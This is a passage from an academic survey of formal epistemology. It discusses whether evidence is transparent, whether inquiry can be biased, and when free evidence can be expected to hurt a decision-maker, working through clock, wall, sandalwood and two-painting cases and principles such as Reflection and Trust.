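Hawthorne and Magidor had rejected Stalnaker's assumption that speakers can always tell what they are presupposing. The clock case raises a similar doubt, because you may be unable to tell exactly how the hand looks to you. Salow concedes that our powers of discrimination are plausibly limited for visual experience too. He replies that a guess is easier to identify than the details of an experience, because the guess has to be one of a fixed list of positions. If you make no guess, your evidence depends on what you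 would have guessed, and you could have found that out at the time by guessing. Salow calls his account "a promissory note" and does not answer the published criticisms in detail.

Williamson objects that the redescription credits people with "cliff-edge knowledge", knowledge that a quantity does not lie even slightly beyond its true value. If the hand is at 51 and you guess 52, the redescription implies that you know it is not at 50, the very next position. If you had guessed correctly, you could not have ruled out 50. It seems strange that you should learn something from a worse measurement that you would not learn from a perfect one, and Williamson calls the consequence absurd.

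Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, reply with a thermometer that displays only a range of temperatures, such as "58 to 62". It has no finer internal estimate, and temperatures near the middle of the range are no more likely than those at the ends. If it shows "58 to 62" when the temperature is 58, you seem to know that the temperature is not 57. No other reading would have been more accurate, so the complaint about worse measurements does not apply. They admit that our sense of temperature probably doesn't work like this between 60 and 70 degrees, where the middle is usually more likely, but their point requires only that it work like this over some range.

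Cohen and Comesaña also argue that Williamson's model has an equally strange consequence. Suppose a tree looks and is 30 metres tall, and you can only just rule out its being 13.793 metres tall. If the tree were a millimetre shorter but looked the same, you could no longer rule out its being 13.793 metres tall. They claim that any model that avoids one of these oddities must accept the other. If so, this dispute does not settle whether evidence is transparent, and the case for transparency needs an independent argument.

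### The argument from biased inquiry

Salow supplies one. Suppose you would like to be confident that your colleagues like you, whether or not they do. You might try to arrange an inquiry that will probably produce evidence that they do. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, by your present evidence, the expected support for the claim afterwards is greater than its support now. His argument is then:

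1. If evidence could be opaque, people could knowingly set up inquiries biased towards conclusions of their choice.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. So evidence is always transparent.

The definition concerns the evidence you will get, not the beliefs you will form. You might become more confident of a claim by printing the case for it in an attractive typeface and the case against it in Comic Sans, but this exploits a weakness in your reasoning without changing your evidence. Salow also excludes plans that rely on forgetting, such as asking a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, knowing that you will have forgotten the request by then. Finally, he excludes acts that are themselves evidence for the claim, as smoking is evidence that you will get lung cancer.

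An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit can make the second premise look false. He suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader knows how she chose her books. She is like a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror expected to hear damaging facts, so she should become more confident of guilt only if the facts are more damaging than she expected, and less confident if they are less damaging.

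You also cannot guarantee evidence for a hypothesis by choosing when to stop an experiment. Suppose you know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you decide to toss it until heads are ahead. You are certain to finish with more heads than tails, but a result of 50 heads and 49 tails is evidence that the coin is fair.

If evidence is transparent and you lose none of it, the second premise follows from the rules of probability, because the credences you might end up with average out to your present credence, as they did in the Red Rum case. Salow cannot use this proof to argue for transparency, because it assumes transparency. He has to rely on how implausible particular schemes for biasing an inquiry seem, and he admits that this is not conclusive.

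To support the first premise, he describes two schemes that should work if evidence can be opaque. In the first, a friend who knows whether you are popular paints a white wall red if you are, and otherwise shines a red light on it. You then look at the wall. On the account of the red wall that permits opaque evidence, if the wall is red, you learn that it is, and so that you are popular. If you are unpopular, you learn nothing. You may therefore get evidence that you are popular, with no risk of getting evidence that you are not.

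In the second scheme, your friend sets an unmarked clock to 53 if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. Suppose your credence that you are popular is 0.5. If you are popular, the hand is at 53 and you can't rule out any of the three positions by glancing at it, so your credence stays at 0.5. If you are unpopular and the hand is at 52, you can rule out 54, where the hand could be only if you were unpopular. Your credence that you are popular then rises to 2/3, and the same happens if the hand is at 54. So looking raises your confidence only if you are unpopular, and your expected credence after looking is about 0.58.

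Salow thinks it is obvious that neither scheme would work. A defender of opaque evidence might agree, but say that evidence need not make you more confident if you cannot tell that you have it. Salow answers with a scheme that gives you evidence that you are popular whether or not you are. If you are popular, your friend presents you with a red wall and a real bird call. If you are not, she tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the red wall with a white one under a red light or the bird call with a flute. In each unpopular case, the item that is still genuine rules out the other unpopular case, and nothing rules out your being popular. Starting from 0.5, your credence should rise to 1 if you are popular and to 2/3 if you are not. You know all this in advance, so afterwards you know that you have received evidence that you are popular, and it would be odd to ignore it.

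One could also reply that your friend's instructions give you reason to distrust the light, and so change what you can learn from the wall. Salow points out that if you already think it extremely unlikely that you are unpopular, you have little more reason to distrust the light than in everyday life. He adds that even an ordinary glance at a wall is suspicious on this account, because it is biased towards the claim that the wall is the colour it looks.

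Similar schemes are possible if evidence is always true but sometimes opaque. Salow shows that there must then be either two possibilities related like those in the wall scheme or three related like those in the clock scheme. If you know in advance that only those possibilities remain, and your prior gives each of them some probability, your expected future credence in one of them will be higher than your present credence.

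Salow calls his conclusion radical and allows that some readers will decide instead that biased inquiry is possible. He also suspects that a weaker principle might do, on which evidence can be opaque but rational people must always be sure that theirs is transparent and will remain so. This would protect the advice to look first, because someone with that certainty could never expect to lose by looking. It is less clear why a rational person who knew that evidence is sometimes opaque would have to be sure that hers never is, and Salow leaves that question to other work.

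### Das's case for accepting bias

Das agrees that opaque evidence makes biased inquiry possible, but he draws the opposite conclusion and gives up the claim that free evidence is always worth having. He starts from the view that our evidence can include facts about the world around us. Our senses sometimes mislead us without any sign of it, so if evidence is always true, this view makes some evidence opaque.

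Das defines bias more strictly than Salow does. On his definition, an inquiry is biased towards a claim if your credence in the claim is certain to rise. In his example, you are 0.99 confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. You split the remaining 0.01 equally between its being white sandalwood under a red light and its being red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You look at the wall and smell it. If there is no trick, your credence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 1. If there is one, the sense that works properly rules out the other trick, and your credence rises to about 0.995.

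Suppose you must choose between a sure 99.25 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood. You now value the ticket at 99 cents, so you would take the money. After looking and smelling, you would value the ticket at 99.5 cents or more whatever happened, so you would take it. By your present credences, the inquiry costs you a quarter of a cent.

Das proves that this can be done with any inquiry that is biased in his sense. You are offered a choice between a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and a sure dollar amount halfway between your present credence and the lowest credence you might end up with. You would choose the sure amount now but the ticket after the inquiry, which is the worse choice by your present credences.

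One could avoid the problem by holding that your evidence concerns only how things seem to you. Das thinks this view may not make evidence transparent either. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may briefly mistake a sensation of cold for one of heat and not be able to tell. He also argues that the view leads towards scepticism. An infant who sees a hand for the first time should be confident that something hand-shaped is in front of her. If her evidence is only that there seems to be, she must already have thought an illusion improbable, before she had any experience to base this on. Some philosophers accept that we can have such reasons prior to experience, but Das considers this a serious drawback.

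Another way to avoid the problem is to give up conditionalization. Das objects that any updating rule preventing bias here would make you ignore evidence. In the sandalwood case, you rule out at least one possibility in which the wall is not red sandalwood and none in which it is, so it seems wrong to forbid you to become more confident that it is.

These arguments show that transparency has implausible consequences, but they don't show that Salow's schemes would work. So we have to choose which claim to reject as absurd, that those schemes would work or that we never learn directly what colour a wall is.

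### Whether biased inquiries are the harmful ones

The complaint that opaque evidence would permit biased inquiry is not equivalent to the complaint that it would make free evidence harmful.

In the painted wall example, suppose that red and white are equally likely. Your credence in red will rise to 1 if the wall is red and stay at 0.5 if it is white. Your expected credence in red is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so looking is strongly biased towards red in Salow's sense.

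Yet looking cannot make any decision worse. If the wall is white, your credences are unchanged, so you choose what you would have chosen without looking. If it is red, you know that it is, so you choose the best option for a red wall. Das gives an example in which red has a probability of 0.99, and a gamble pays $100 if the wall is red and costs $10,000 if it is white. Without looking, you expect to lose $1 by accepting, so you decline. If you look, you accept only when the wall is red, so looking is worth an expected $99.

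The unmarked clock is the reverse. Looking leads to a certain loss of 60 cents, even though the glance isn't biased about where the hand is. If all 60 positions are equally likely, your credence in odd is as likely to become 2/3 as 1/3, so on average it stays at 0.5. Your credence in 52 will be 1/3 if the hand is at 51, 52 or 53 and zero otherwise, which averages to 1/60. The same is true of every position, and so of every claim about where the hand is.

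| Case | Claim | Credence before | Expected credence after | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Rum tip | he wins | 0.45 | 0.45 | gain of 20 cents |
| painted wall | the wall is red | 0.5 | 0.75 | never negative |
| clock, all positions equally likely | the position is odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | loss of 60 cents |
| clock set by your friend | you are popular | 0.5 | 0.58 | loss of 30 cents |
| clock seen for longer at odd positions | the position is odd | 0.5 | 0.83 | loss of 10 cents |

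In the fourth row, the bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you are popular. You would decline it now. After looking, you would buy it only if you were unpopular.

Evidence can be expected to harm you without biasing you, because bias depends only on how high your credence will be on average, while harm also depends on whether it will be high when the claim is true. With the uniform clock, your confidence that the hand is at an odd position goes up when it is at an even position and down when it is at an odd one, and these errors cancel out on average.

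Das proves that inquiries biased in his stricter sense can always do harm, but an inquiry can also do harm without that kind of bias. He describes a version of the sandalwood case in which each trick has an independent probability of 0.01, so both might be in play at once. If both are, you learn nothing and your credence stays the same, so it is not certain to rise. Looking and smelling can still hurt you if you are offered a gamble that pays $100 if the wall is red sandalwood and costs $5,000 if it is not. You would decline the gamble now, but if you look and smell first, you will accept it unless both tricks are in play, for an average loss of 99 cents.

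So Salow's second premise does not directly rule out Ahmed and Salow's clock, since a glance at that clock is not biased towards anything. To apply his argument to it, he has to change the prior, as he does when the friend sets the hand to one of three positions. A much smaller change would do. Suppose that 52 is twice as likely as each of the other 59 positions. Your credence in 53 before looking is 1/61, and your expected credence in it afterwards is a twelfth higher. If nobody can set up a biased inquiry, then the account of what you learn from a glance is wrong for this clock. It is hard to see how a slight change in the odds could affect what you learn by looking, so the account is presumably wrong for the uniform clock too.

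The argument therefore does apply to the clock, if the second premise holds for every kind of bias. But the premise is less convincing for the painted wall than for Salow's other schemes. Looking at the wall makes you more confident that you are popular only if you are, so a defender of opaque evidence can say that you have found out the truth. She cannot say this about the clock your friend sets, which raises your confidence only when you are unpopular, or about the wall with the bird call, which raises it either way. Looking can also make your decisions worse in those two schemes. So someone who only wants to keep Good's theorem could allow opaque evidence like the painted wall's, and reject only accounts on which looking can do harm.

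## The view that opaque evidence can still be guaranteed to help

Looking at Salow's painted wall cannot make any decision worse, although your evidence is opaque if the wall is white. So a partition is sufficient but not necessary to guarantee that free evidence has value. This allows a middle position, on which evidence can be opaque but only in ways that never make it harmful. To judge this position, we need to know which kinds of opacity are harmless and whether our evidence is ever opaque in other ways.

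### Three conditions

The economist Geanakoplos settled the mathematical part of this before philosophers took it up. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021), he proves a theorem that he first circulated in 1989. If the evidence you would have after looking is reflexive, transitive and nested, you can expect to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing now, whatever your prior or decision.

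In other words, what you learn is always true, positive access holds, and whenever two of the things you might learn are compatible, one of them implies the other. A partition meets the last condition trivially, because no two of its members are compatible.

Geanakoplos also proves the converse. If a frame lacks any of the three properties, there is a prior and a decision for which looking is expected to hurt.

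If reflexivity fails, there is a world that your evidence rules out when you are in it. Someone can offer you a bet that pays a little in every other world and loses you a lot in that one. If the loss is large enough, you will decline the bet whenever your evidence leaves that world open, but you will accept it when you are in it.

The unmarked clock showed what can happen without transitivity, but its evidence sets were not nested either. Geanakoplos gives an example in which only transitivity fails. There are three equally likely worlds, a, b and c. At b your evidence rules out a, and at a and c it rules out nothing. A bet wins $3 at c and loses $2 at a or b. Its expected value is −33 cents before you look, so you would decline it. If you look and the world is b, the bet seems to be worth 50 cents, because you now think c has a probability of one half. You accept and lose $2. At a and c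 you still decline, so looking costs you 67 cents on average.

The most important case for the middle position is the one where only nesting fails, because many philosophers who accept opaque evidence still accept the other two conditions.

Geanakoplos meant his theorem to apply to agents who make mistakes in processing information, not to rational people. He wanted to find out which mistakes would lead such agents to bet against one another. He compares most people to Dr Watson, who would notice a dog barking in the night but would not notice its silence. In one of his examples, scientists would detect gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying, but would not notice the absence of gamma rays if there were none, and so would remain in doubt. An agent who became aware of such errors would correct them, and his evidence would then form a partition. Economists still often read these models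 this way. For instance, Fukuda's *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets* (2019) describes someone who is ignorant of her own ignorance as "boundedly rational".

On that reading, Good's theorem holds for rational agents, and the three conditions specify how irrational an agent can be before free evidence can be expected to hurt her. Philosophers such as Dorst and Das instead use the same frames to describe what a person's evidence is, and assume that she responds to it perfectly. For example, someone looking at a white wall under a red light has not overlooked anything. If her evidence violates one of the conditions, better reasoning will not protect her from the expected harm.

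### Why evidence that forms a tree cannot hurt

When a frame is reflexive, transitive and nested, its evidence sets form a tree in which each set's branches are the smaller evidence sets it contains. We can prove that looking never hurts by starting with the smallest sets and working up. The proof below follows the inductions that Geanakoplos and Dorst use, and assumes finitely many worlds.

The core of an evidence set S is the set of worlds where your evidence is exactly S. By transitivity, your evidence at any other world in S also rules out every world that S rules out, so it is a smaller set inside S. The next step is to consider the largest evidence sets strictly inside S.

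- No two of them overlap. If they did, nesting would require one to contain the other, and the one inside would not be among the largest.
- None of them contains a world from the core. If one did, transitivity would make the evidence at that world smaller than S.
- Every world in S outside the core belongs to one of them, because by reflexivity it belongs to its own evidence set.

So the core and these largest subsets divide S up with nothing missing and nothing counted twice.

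We must show that choosing the best act given your evidence at each world in S does at least as well, on average over S, as choosing any single act throughout. If S contains no smaller evidence set, every world in S is in its core. You then choose the same act at every world, and that act is the best on average over S, so the claim holds.

If S does contain smaller evidence sets, suppose that we have already proved the claim for each of them. Let a* be the act that S recommends, which is the best fixed act on average over S. In the core you choose a*. In each of the largest subsets, the claim implies that your choices do at least as well on average as any fixed act, including a*. Averaging over all the parts, your choices do at least as well as a* over S, and so at least as well as any other fixed act.

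Finally, the largest evidence sets in the frame do not overlap, and together they cover every world. The claim holds for each of them, so it holds for the whole frame. Deciding now means choosing one act for all worlds, so looking first is at least as good.

The act a* is best on average over all of S, but you choose it only in the core, where it may be a poor choice. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that you do at least as well overall as you would by choosing a* throughout S. In Ahmed and Salow's tax analogy, a federal government sets the tax regime that would be best for the whole country, then lets some states replace it with one that suits them better. The federal regime may suit the remaining places badly, but national income is still no lower than it would be if that regime applied everywhere.

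### What the conditions allow

In Dorst's slightly different characterization, the prior frames in which evidence always has value are those that are transitive, shift-reflexive and shift-nested. Transitivity is the condition already described. A frame is shift-reflexive if every world that some evidence set leaves open belongs to its own evidence set. You should then always be sure that your evidence is true, though it could be false in a world that no evidence set leaves open. A frame is shift-nested if, whenever one evidence set leaves two worlds open, either the evidence sets at those two worlds are disjoint or one contains the other.

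These conditions are weaker because Dorst calculates what you should expect at each world from the evidence you have there, so worlds which that evidence rules out don't affect the result. Geanakoplos calculates expectations from the prior, which covers every world. The two sets of conditions on what you would learn by looking are the same if you have not yet looked and your present evidence leaves every world open.

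Dorst's result also covers someone who gathers no new evidence. Even if she is unsure what her present evidence supports, the conditions guarantee that she can expect to do at least as well by following it, whatever it supports, as by taking any particular option. For later evidence, he adds the condition that she must be sure not to lose information. His converse is also stronger, since it holds for any given prior that gives every world some probability. He reached these frames through Trust, a principle about deferring to one's evidence, and discovered only afterwards that Geanakoplos had identified the same class. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that outside prior frames, Trust no longer guarantees value and a stronger principle, Total Trust, is needed.

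The conditions allow a great deal of uncertainty about one's evidence. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that looking will tell you nothing. Otherwise, you will get transparent evidence that supports a credence of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 in some claim, each with a probability of 0.33. If you learn nothing, your evidence leaves every world open, so you should be 0.99 confident that it supports one of those three credences, with no idea which. But if the claim is false in the world where you learn nothing, your evidence there supports a credence of 0.495. You would then be almost certain of something false about what you should think. The frame is still a tree, so looking can't be expected to hurt.

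However, in a prior frame that meets the conditions, you can never be certain that your evidence is opaque. Every evidence set contains at least one of the smallest sets of a tree, and evidence is transparent there because all the worlds in such a set have the same evidence. Someone who thinks that perception is always inexact, and that we can know this, therefore cannot hold the middle position.

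Anyone who agrees with Salow that biased inquiry is impossible cannot hold the middle position either, because opaque evidence permits biased inquiry even when the frame is a tree. Defenders of that position have to say that this sort of bias is harmless, as one can say about the painted wall.

### When evidence comes in a fixed order

Geanakoplos and Dorst each describe a kind of thinker whose evidence would be nested. Geanakoplos's thinker recalls a list of reports, each good or bad, always in the same order, but gets further down the list at some times than at others. Someone who remembers the third report, for example, also remembers the first two. So for any two occasions, either the memories conflict about a report recalled both times, or one memory includes the other. Geanakoplos proves that any reflexive and nested frame can be redescribed in this way.

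Dorst considers a case where your evidence supports a sequence of conclusions, and the worlds it leaves open are those where it supports the same sequence or a continuation of it. Concluding p and then q is a different line of reasoning from concluding q and then p, so lines of reasoning branch like a tree and never rejoin after they diverge. He proves that a frame has this structure exactly when it is reflexive, transitive and nested.

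Nesting is natural for evidence that builds up in a fixed order, but it is less clear why evidence from two separate sources should have an order.

### Two paintings

Dorst illustrates the problem with two paintings, each of which may be real or fake. When you look at a real painting, you can tell that it is real, but when you look at a fake, you cannot tell that it is fake. With one painting, this is the same as the painted wall case, and looking is safe. With two, there are four possible worlds. If only one painting is real, you learn that it is real but not whether the other is. If both are real, you learn that they are, and if both are fake, you learn nothing.

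This frame is reflexive and transitive but not nested, because "the first is real" and "the second is real" are compatible and neither implies the other. Geanakoplos uses the same frame to describe someone who remembers good reports and disregards bad ones.

Dorst does not attach a bet to the case, but we can add one. Suppose the four worlds are equally likely, and a bet that costs 45 cents pays $1 if both paintings are real. Before you look, your credence that both are real is 1/4, so you would expect to lose 20 cents on the bet and would decline it.

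| If the real paintings are | your evidence leaves open | credence that both are real | you | you get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | both | 1 | buy | 55 cents |
| only the first | both, only the first | 1/2 | buy | −45 cents |
| only the second | both, only the second | 1/2 | buy | −45 cents |
| neither | all four | 1/4 | decline | 0 |

You buy the bet in three of the four worlds. The average result is (55 − 45 − 45 + 0)/4, a loss of 8.75 cents, although you could have declined for free.

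If only one painting is real, whichever it is, you buy because you may be in the world where both are real and you win 55 cents. The same possible win justifies buying in both cases, so a win in one world has to offset losses in two. Nesting prevents this double counting because it keeps the largest subsets in the proof from overlapping. Here they overlap in the world where both paintings are real.

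Looking is expected to hurt at prices between a third of a dollar and 50 cents. It is expected to help above 50 cents, because you then buy only when you know that both paintings are real, and between 25 cents and a third of a dollar, because the one win outweighs the two losses.

Looking at just one of the paintings would have helped even at 45 cents. If you look only at the first, you buy whenever it is real, so you win 55 cents in one world and lose 45 cents in another, for an average gain of 2.5 cents. The same is true if you look only at the second. But looking at both leaves you worse off on average than looking at neither.

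### Are such cases possible?

Dorst credits Das and Williamson with this objection to nesting. Das argues that if we accept opaque evidence because our senses can mislead us without any sign of it, we should expect nesting to fail too. We have several ways of finding out about the world, and they can fail separately, as sight and smell could in the case of the red sandalwood wall.

Das supposes that the failures are probabilistically independent, which makes the case more natural, but the objection does not need this. Nesting depends only on which worlds your evidence leaves open, so nesting fails as long as each source can go wrong while the other works, and both can work at once. The probabilities affect only which bets do the harm.

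Free evidence can be expected to hurt even if you always know which option you prefer. One could object to the bet on the paintings, as with the clock, that you must at least know this, and in that bet you sometimes don't. When both paintings are fakes, you decline, but you think it 3/4 likely that you are in a world where you would buy. If you noticed that you preferred to decline, you could infer that both were fakes. But suppose you know beforehand that at least one painting is real, and the three remaining worlds are equally likely. You would still decline before looking, since your credence that both are real is 1/3. After looking, you would buy in every world, so you would learn nothing from noticing your preference, and you would lose 11.7 cents on average. Geanakoplos has an example with the same structure.

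He also shows exactly how much such self-knowledge helps. If what you learn is always true and you always know what you are choosing, it is enough that the frame is "positively balanced", a weaker condition than nesting. Roughly, a frame is positively balanced if we can give each evidence set a weight of zero or more so that, for every world, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The original unmarked clock meets this condition because each position belongs to three evidence sets, and each set can have weight 1/3, so Ahmed and Salow had to change the clock to deal with this reply. The three-world version of the paintings does not meet it. The world where only the first is real belongs to just one evidence set, which must therefore have weight 1, and the same holds for the world where only the second is real. The world where both are real belongs to both sets, so its weights add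 up to at least 2.

Requiring that you always know your own credences would remove the harm, but only by ruling out opaque evidence. In a prior frame, you give positive credence to exactly the worlds that your evidence leaves open, so if you always knew your credences, you would always know your evidence.

### Dorst's reply from conditionals

Dorst replies that the description of the two paintings is incoherent, given two principles about conditionals. The first is that you should be sure of "if q, then p" whenever you should be sure of p on the supposition that q. The second is that, unless q is a contradiction, you should not be sure of both "if q, then p" and "if q, then not p".

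Suppose only the first painting is real. Your evidence then leaves open that both are real or that only the first is. On the supposition that they are not both real, you should be sure that only the first is. So by the first principle, you should be sure that if they are not both real, only the first is. Whatever you should be sure of is true in every world your evidence leaves open, so this conditional is true in the world where both are real. In that world, your evidence leaves open only that both are real, so you should be sure of the conditional there too.

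We can run the same argument from the world where only the second is real. It shows that, when both are real, you should also be sure that if they are not both real, only the second is. Under the second principle, you may not be sure of both conditionals.

Dorst argues that these conditionals are not trivial even when you know that both paintings are real, and so know that the "if" part is false. He is sure that Oswald shot Kennedy, and also sure that if Oswald didn't, someone else did, but he is not sure that if Oswald didn't, no one did. On his view, conditionals like these show which of our certainties are more robust, meaning which ones we would keep if we had to give up others. He would sooner give up the belief that Oswald was the killer than the belief that someone was. In the case of the paintings, your certainty about the first would have to be both more and less robust than your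 certainty about the second.

He proves that a reflexive and transitive frame avoids this kind of conflict exactly when it is nested. To remedy the conflict, he divides the world in which both paintings are real into three. In the first, your evidence about the first painting is more robust. In the second, your evidence about the second painting is more robust, and in the third, they are equally robust. If only the first painting is real, the only one of these three worlds you leave open is the first. If only the second painting is real, you leave open only the second world. The evidence sets no longer overlap, and the frame is a tree.

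The remedy removes the loss. Suppose the three new worlds are equally likely, each with probability 1/12. If only the first painting is real, your credence that both are real is (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/4) = 1/4, so you decline the bet at 45 cents. You also decline if only the second is real. You buy only when both are real, so looking is now worth 13.75 cents.

But this changes what you learn from a fake. Suppose only the first painting is real. In the original case, your credence that the second is real stays at 1/2, as it should if you cannot tell a fake from a real painting by looking. In Dorst's version it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so you gain evidence that the second is a fake. Choosing other probabilities for the new worlds doesn't solve the problem. You cannot leave the same world open both when only the first is real and when only the second is. If we treat the paintings alike, the worlds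 you leave open in each case get at most half of the probability that both are real, so your credence that the other painting is real can be at most 1/3.

Even more strangely, when both paintings are fakes you learn nothing, and your credence that each is real stays at 1/2. So looking at a fake would lower your credence that it is real only if the other painting were real. This is hard to explain if you examine each painting separately. Knowing which you examined first would not help, because either order would again give four worlds with the same overlap as before.

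The argument from conditionals also assumes that "if they are not both real, only the first is" makes the same claim whatever your evidence is, so that it is either true or false in the world where both are real. There is reason to doubt this. Suppose that both paintings are real, and that one expert has examined only the first and another only the second. The first expert is sure that the first painting is real, so she is sure that if they are not both real, only the first is. The second expert is just as sure that if they are not both real, only the second is. Neither seems to have made a mistake. The natural explanation is that whether such a conditional is acceptable depends on the evidence of the person who accepts it. Dorst applies his principles only to the conditionals of a single person, but her evidence when only the first painting is real differs from her evidence when only the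 second is, as the experts' evidence does. If she then learns that both are real, she can drop both conditionals, and the contradiction does not arise.

Dorst's theorem shows that anyone who rejects nesting has to give up one of Dorst's assumptions about conditionals. That seems easier to accept than the idea that a fake is harder to mistake for a real painting when a real one hangs next to it. The middle position is therefore more convincing for a single fallible source, such as one look at one painting, than for several used together.

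## Trusting your evidence: the principle equivalent to its always having value

The conditions on evidence sets apply to prior frames, which assume that you know how to reason from any given evidence. But people are often unsure what familiar evidence supports. Dorst imagines that you and a colleague look at two spoons of different shapes and judge which is longer. You know that you both have the same evidence. You are fairly confident that the top spoon is longer, but then you learn that she is not. It seems that this should make you less confident. But if you were certain that your evidence supported your own credence, you would conclude that she had misjudged it. Since she has no other evidence about the spoons, you would ignore her opinion. So anyone who takes such disagreement seriously must be unsure what their own evidence supports.

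A probability frame allows for this kind of doubt. It assigns each world a probability function, which gives the credences your evidence supports if you are in that world. These functions need not come from a shared prior. Each is a candidate, because for all you know it is the one your evidence supports. P(q) is the credence in q that your evidence supports, whatever that is, and Cr(q) is your own credence in q, which you know. A candidate is modest if it gives a probability below 1 to the claim that it is the function your evidence supports.

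Dorst uses the name Value for the principle that, in every decision, you expect to do at least as well by making the choice your evidence supports as by taking any fixed option. The question is how Cr must be related to P for Value to hold.

### Reflection forbids modesty

The most obvious proposal is that you should adopt whatever credences you find out your evidence supports. This is Reflection. For any proposition q and any particular probability function ρ,

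Cr(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

Reflection guarantees Value for much the same reason that a partition does. Conditional on the evidence supporting ρ, your expectations match ρ's, so the option that is best by ρ is also best by your own conditional credences.

But you cannot satisfy Reflection if you think the evidence might support a modest candidate. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, gives a simple case. Exactly one of three possibilities is true, and three scientists have opinions about which. The first scientist gives the first possibility a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The second and third scientists favour the second and third possibilities in the same way. You want to defer to whichever scientist is the most accurate. The first scientist is the most accurate only if the first possibility is true, so given that she is the most accurate, you must be certain of that possibility.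 But Reflection requires you to adopt her credence of 0.8.

The same conflict arises with any modest candidate ρ. Conditional on the evidence supporting ρ, you are certain that it does, but ρ gives this a probability below 1. According to Dorst, this happens because when you learn which credences your evidence supports, you learn something that those credences did not reflect.

A weaker principle that concerns one proposition at a time does little to avoid the conflict, as Gallow shows in *Local and Global Deference*. On this principle, your credence in q should be n given that your evidence supports a credence of n in q. Gallow starts from Haim Gaifman's example of three worlds arranged in a circle. At each world, your evidence supports a credence of one half in that world and one half in the next. If you think the three worlds equally likely, you satisfy the weaker principle, although every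 candidate is modest. Gallow proves that the weaker principle differs from Reflection only for candidates that form circles like this.

Even in Gaifman's example, the weaker principle does not guarantee Value. Suppose a bet loses you $1 at the first world, wins you $2 at the second and loses you $3 at the third. Before getting the evidence, you would decline the bet. If you follow the evidence, you still decline at the second and third worlds, but at the first world the bet has an expected value of 50 cents given your evidence, so you accept and lose $1. Following the evidence therefore loses you an average of 33 cents.

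### New Reflection permits an anti-expert

Several philosophers, including David Lewis and Adam Elga, have tried to repair Reflection by giving the candidate the information it lacks. New Reflection says that

Cr(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

Given that your evidence supports ρ, you should adopt the credences ρ gives once it is updated on the fact that your evidence supports it. In the three scientists example, the first scientist would become certain of the first possibility if she learned that she was the most accurate, so you and she agree.

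However, New Reflection requires very little. If your evidence supports a different function at each world, you can work out which world you are in once you learn which function it supports. The principle then requires only that you and the candidate both be certain of that world, and you will be, whatever your credences were before.

It therefore allows you to defer to a source that you know to be wrong. Suppose there are two worlds, a and b, which you think equally likely. In each world, your evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that you are in the other. Dorst gives an example with this structure, using 0.9 instead of 0.8. Sybil and Phan share the same evidence, and one of them has assessed it correctly, but each thinks that the other probably did. If Sybil assessed it correctly, then the evidence supports her opinion that Phan probably did.

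Now suppose you can bet $1 at even odds on either world, or not bet at all. In each world your evidence supports betting on the other, so you are certain to lose $1 if you follow it, even though your credences satisfy New Reflection.

The evidence sets in this frame also meet every condition that Geanakoplos and Dorst place on them. Each candidate leaves both worlds open, so there is only one evidence set, which is a one-member partition. Outside prior frames, those conditions no longer rule out harm, because harm can come from how the evidence distributes credence among the worlds it leaves open.

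Dorst and colleagues contrast the anti-expert with a harmless modest source. This source supports a credence of 0.9 in a if a is actual, and 0.8 in b if b is actual. Each of these credences is closer to the truth than your own 0.5, so you would rather decide by this evidence in every case.

| Source | Support for a if a is actual | Support for a if b is actual | Expected support for a | Even bet on a or b |
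|---|---|---|---|---|
| anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | certain loss |
| modest expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | certain win |

By Salow's definition, the anti-expert is unbiased, but the modest expert is biased towards a because its expected support for a is higher than your present credence. So if we required your credence to equal the support you expect, we would reject the good source and accept the bad one.

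### Simple Trust and Trust

Dorst looks for a principle between these two. He observes that learning the exact credence your evidence supports can count against a claim, even if that credence is fairly high. Suppose that either you or Imani has assessed the evidence correctly. Imani is certain that she has, and you think each of you is equally likely to be right. So the evidence supports a credence of either 1 or 0.5 in the claim that Imani is right. If you learn that it supports 0.5, you can infer that you are right, and your credence that Imani is right should fall to zero.

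Learning that your evidence supports a credence of at least 0.5 is different. This tells you nothing new in the example, and more generally it can only suggest that the supported credence is higher than you expected. If that lowered your credence in q, then learning that the supported credence was below the threshold would have to raise it. You would be treating your evidence as an anti-expert about q. Dorst therefore proposes Simple Trust:

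Cr(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The principle requires that your credence in q be at least t, conditional on your evidence supporting a credence of at least t in q. Applying it to the negation of q shows that your credence in q should also be at most t, conditional on your evidence supporting a credence of at most t. Together, these requirements do not entail Reflection. In the Imani case, you satisfy both, but your credence conditional on the supported credence being exactly 0.5 is zero, whereas Reflection requires it to be 0.5.

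The anti-expert violates Simple Trust. Given that the evidence supports a credence of at least 0.8 in a, you can infer that b is actual, so your credence in a is zero.

The principle also limits how far your opinion of a claim can differ from your opinion of the evidence for it. If you are at least 0.9 confident that your evidence supports a credence of at least 0.9 in q, Simple Trust requires your credence in q to be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

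You should presumably go on trusting your evidence when you learn something else, p. The principle that Dorst calls Trust adds this:

Cr(q | p & P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst proves that Trust holds throughout a frame exactly when two other principles do. The first says that if you learn p, and you are then sure that your evidence together with p supports a credence in q within some range, your credence should be in that range. The second says that learning that your evidence supports a high credence in q should never make you less confident of q. Dorst compares the first to a map and the second to a compass. A map helps you work out where to go once you have your bearings, but it will send you in the wrong direction if you have turned round without noticing. Sybil and Phan satisfy the first principle but not the second.

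### How Trust is related to Value

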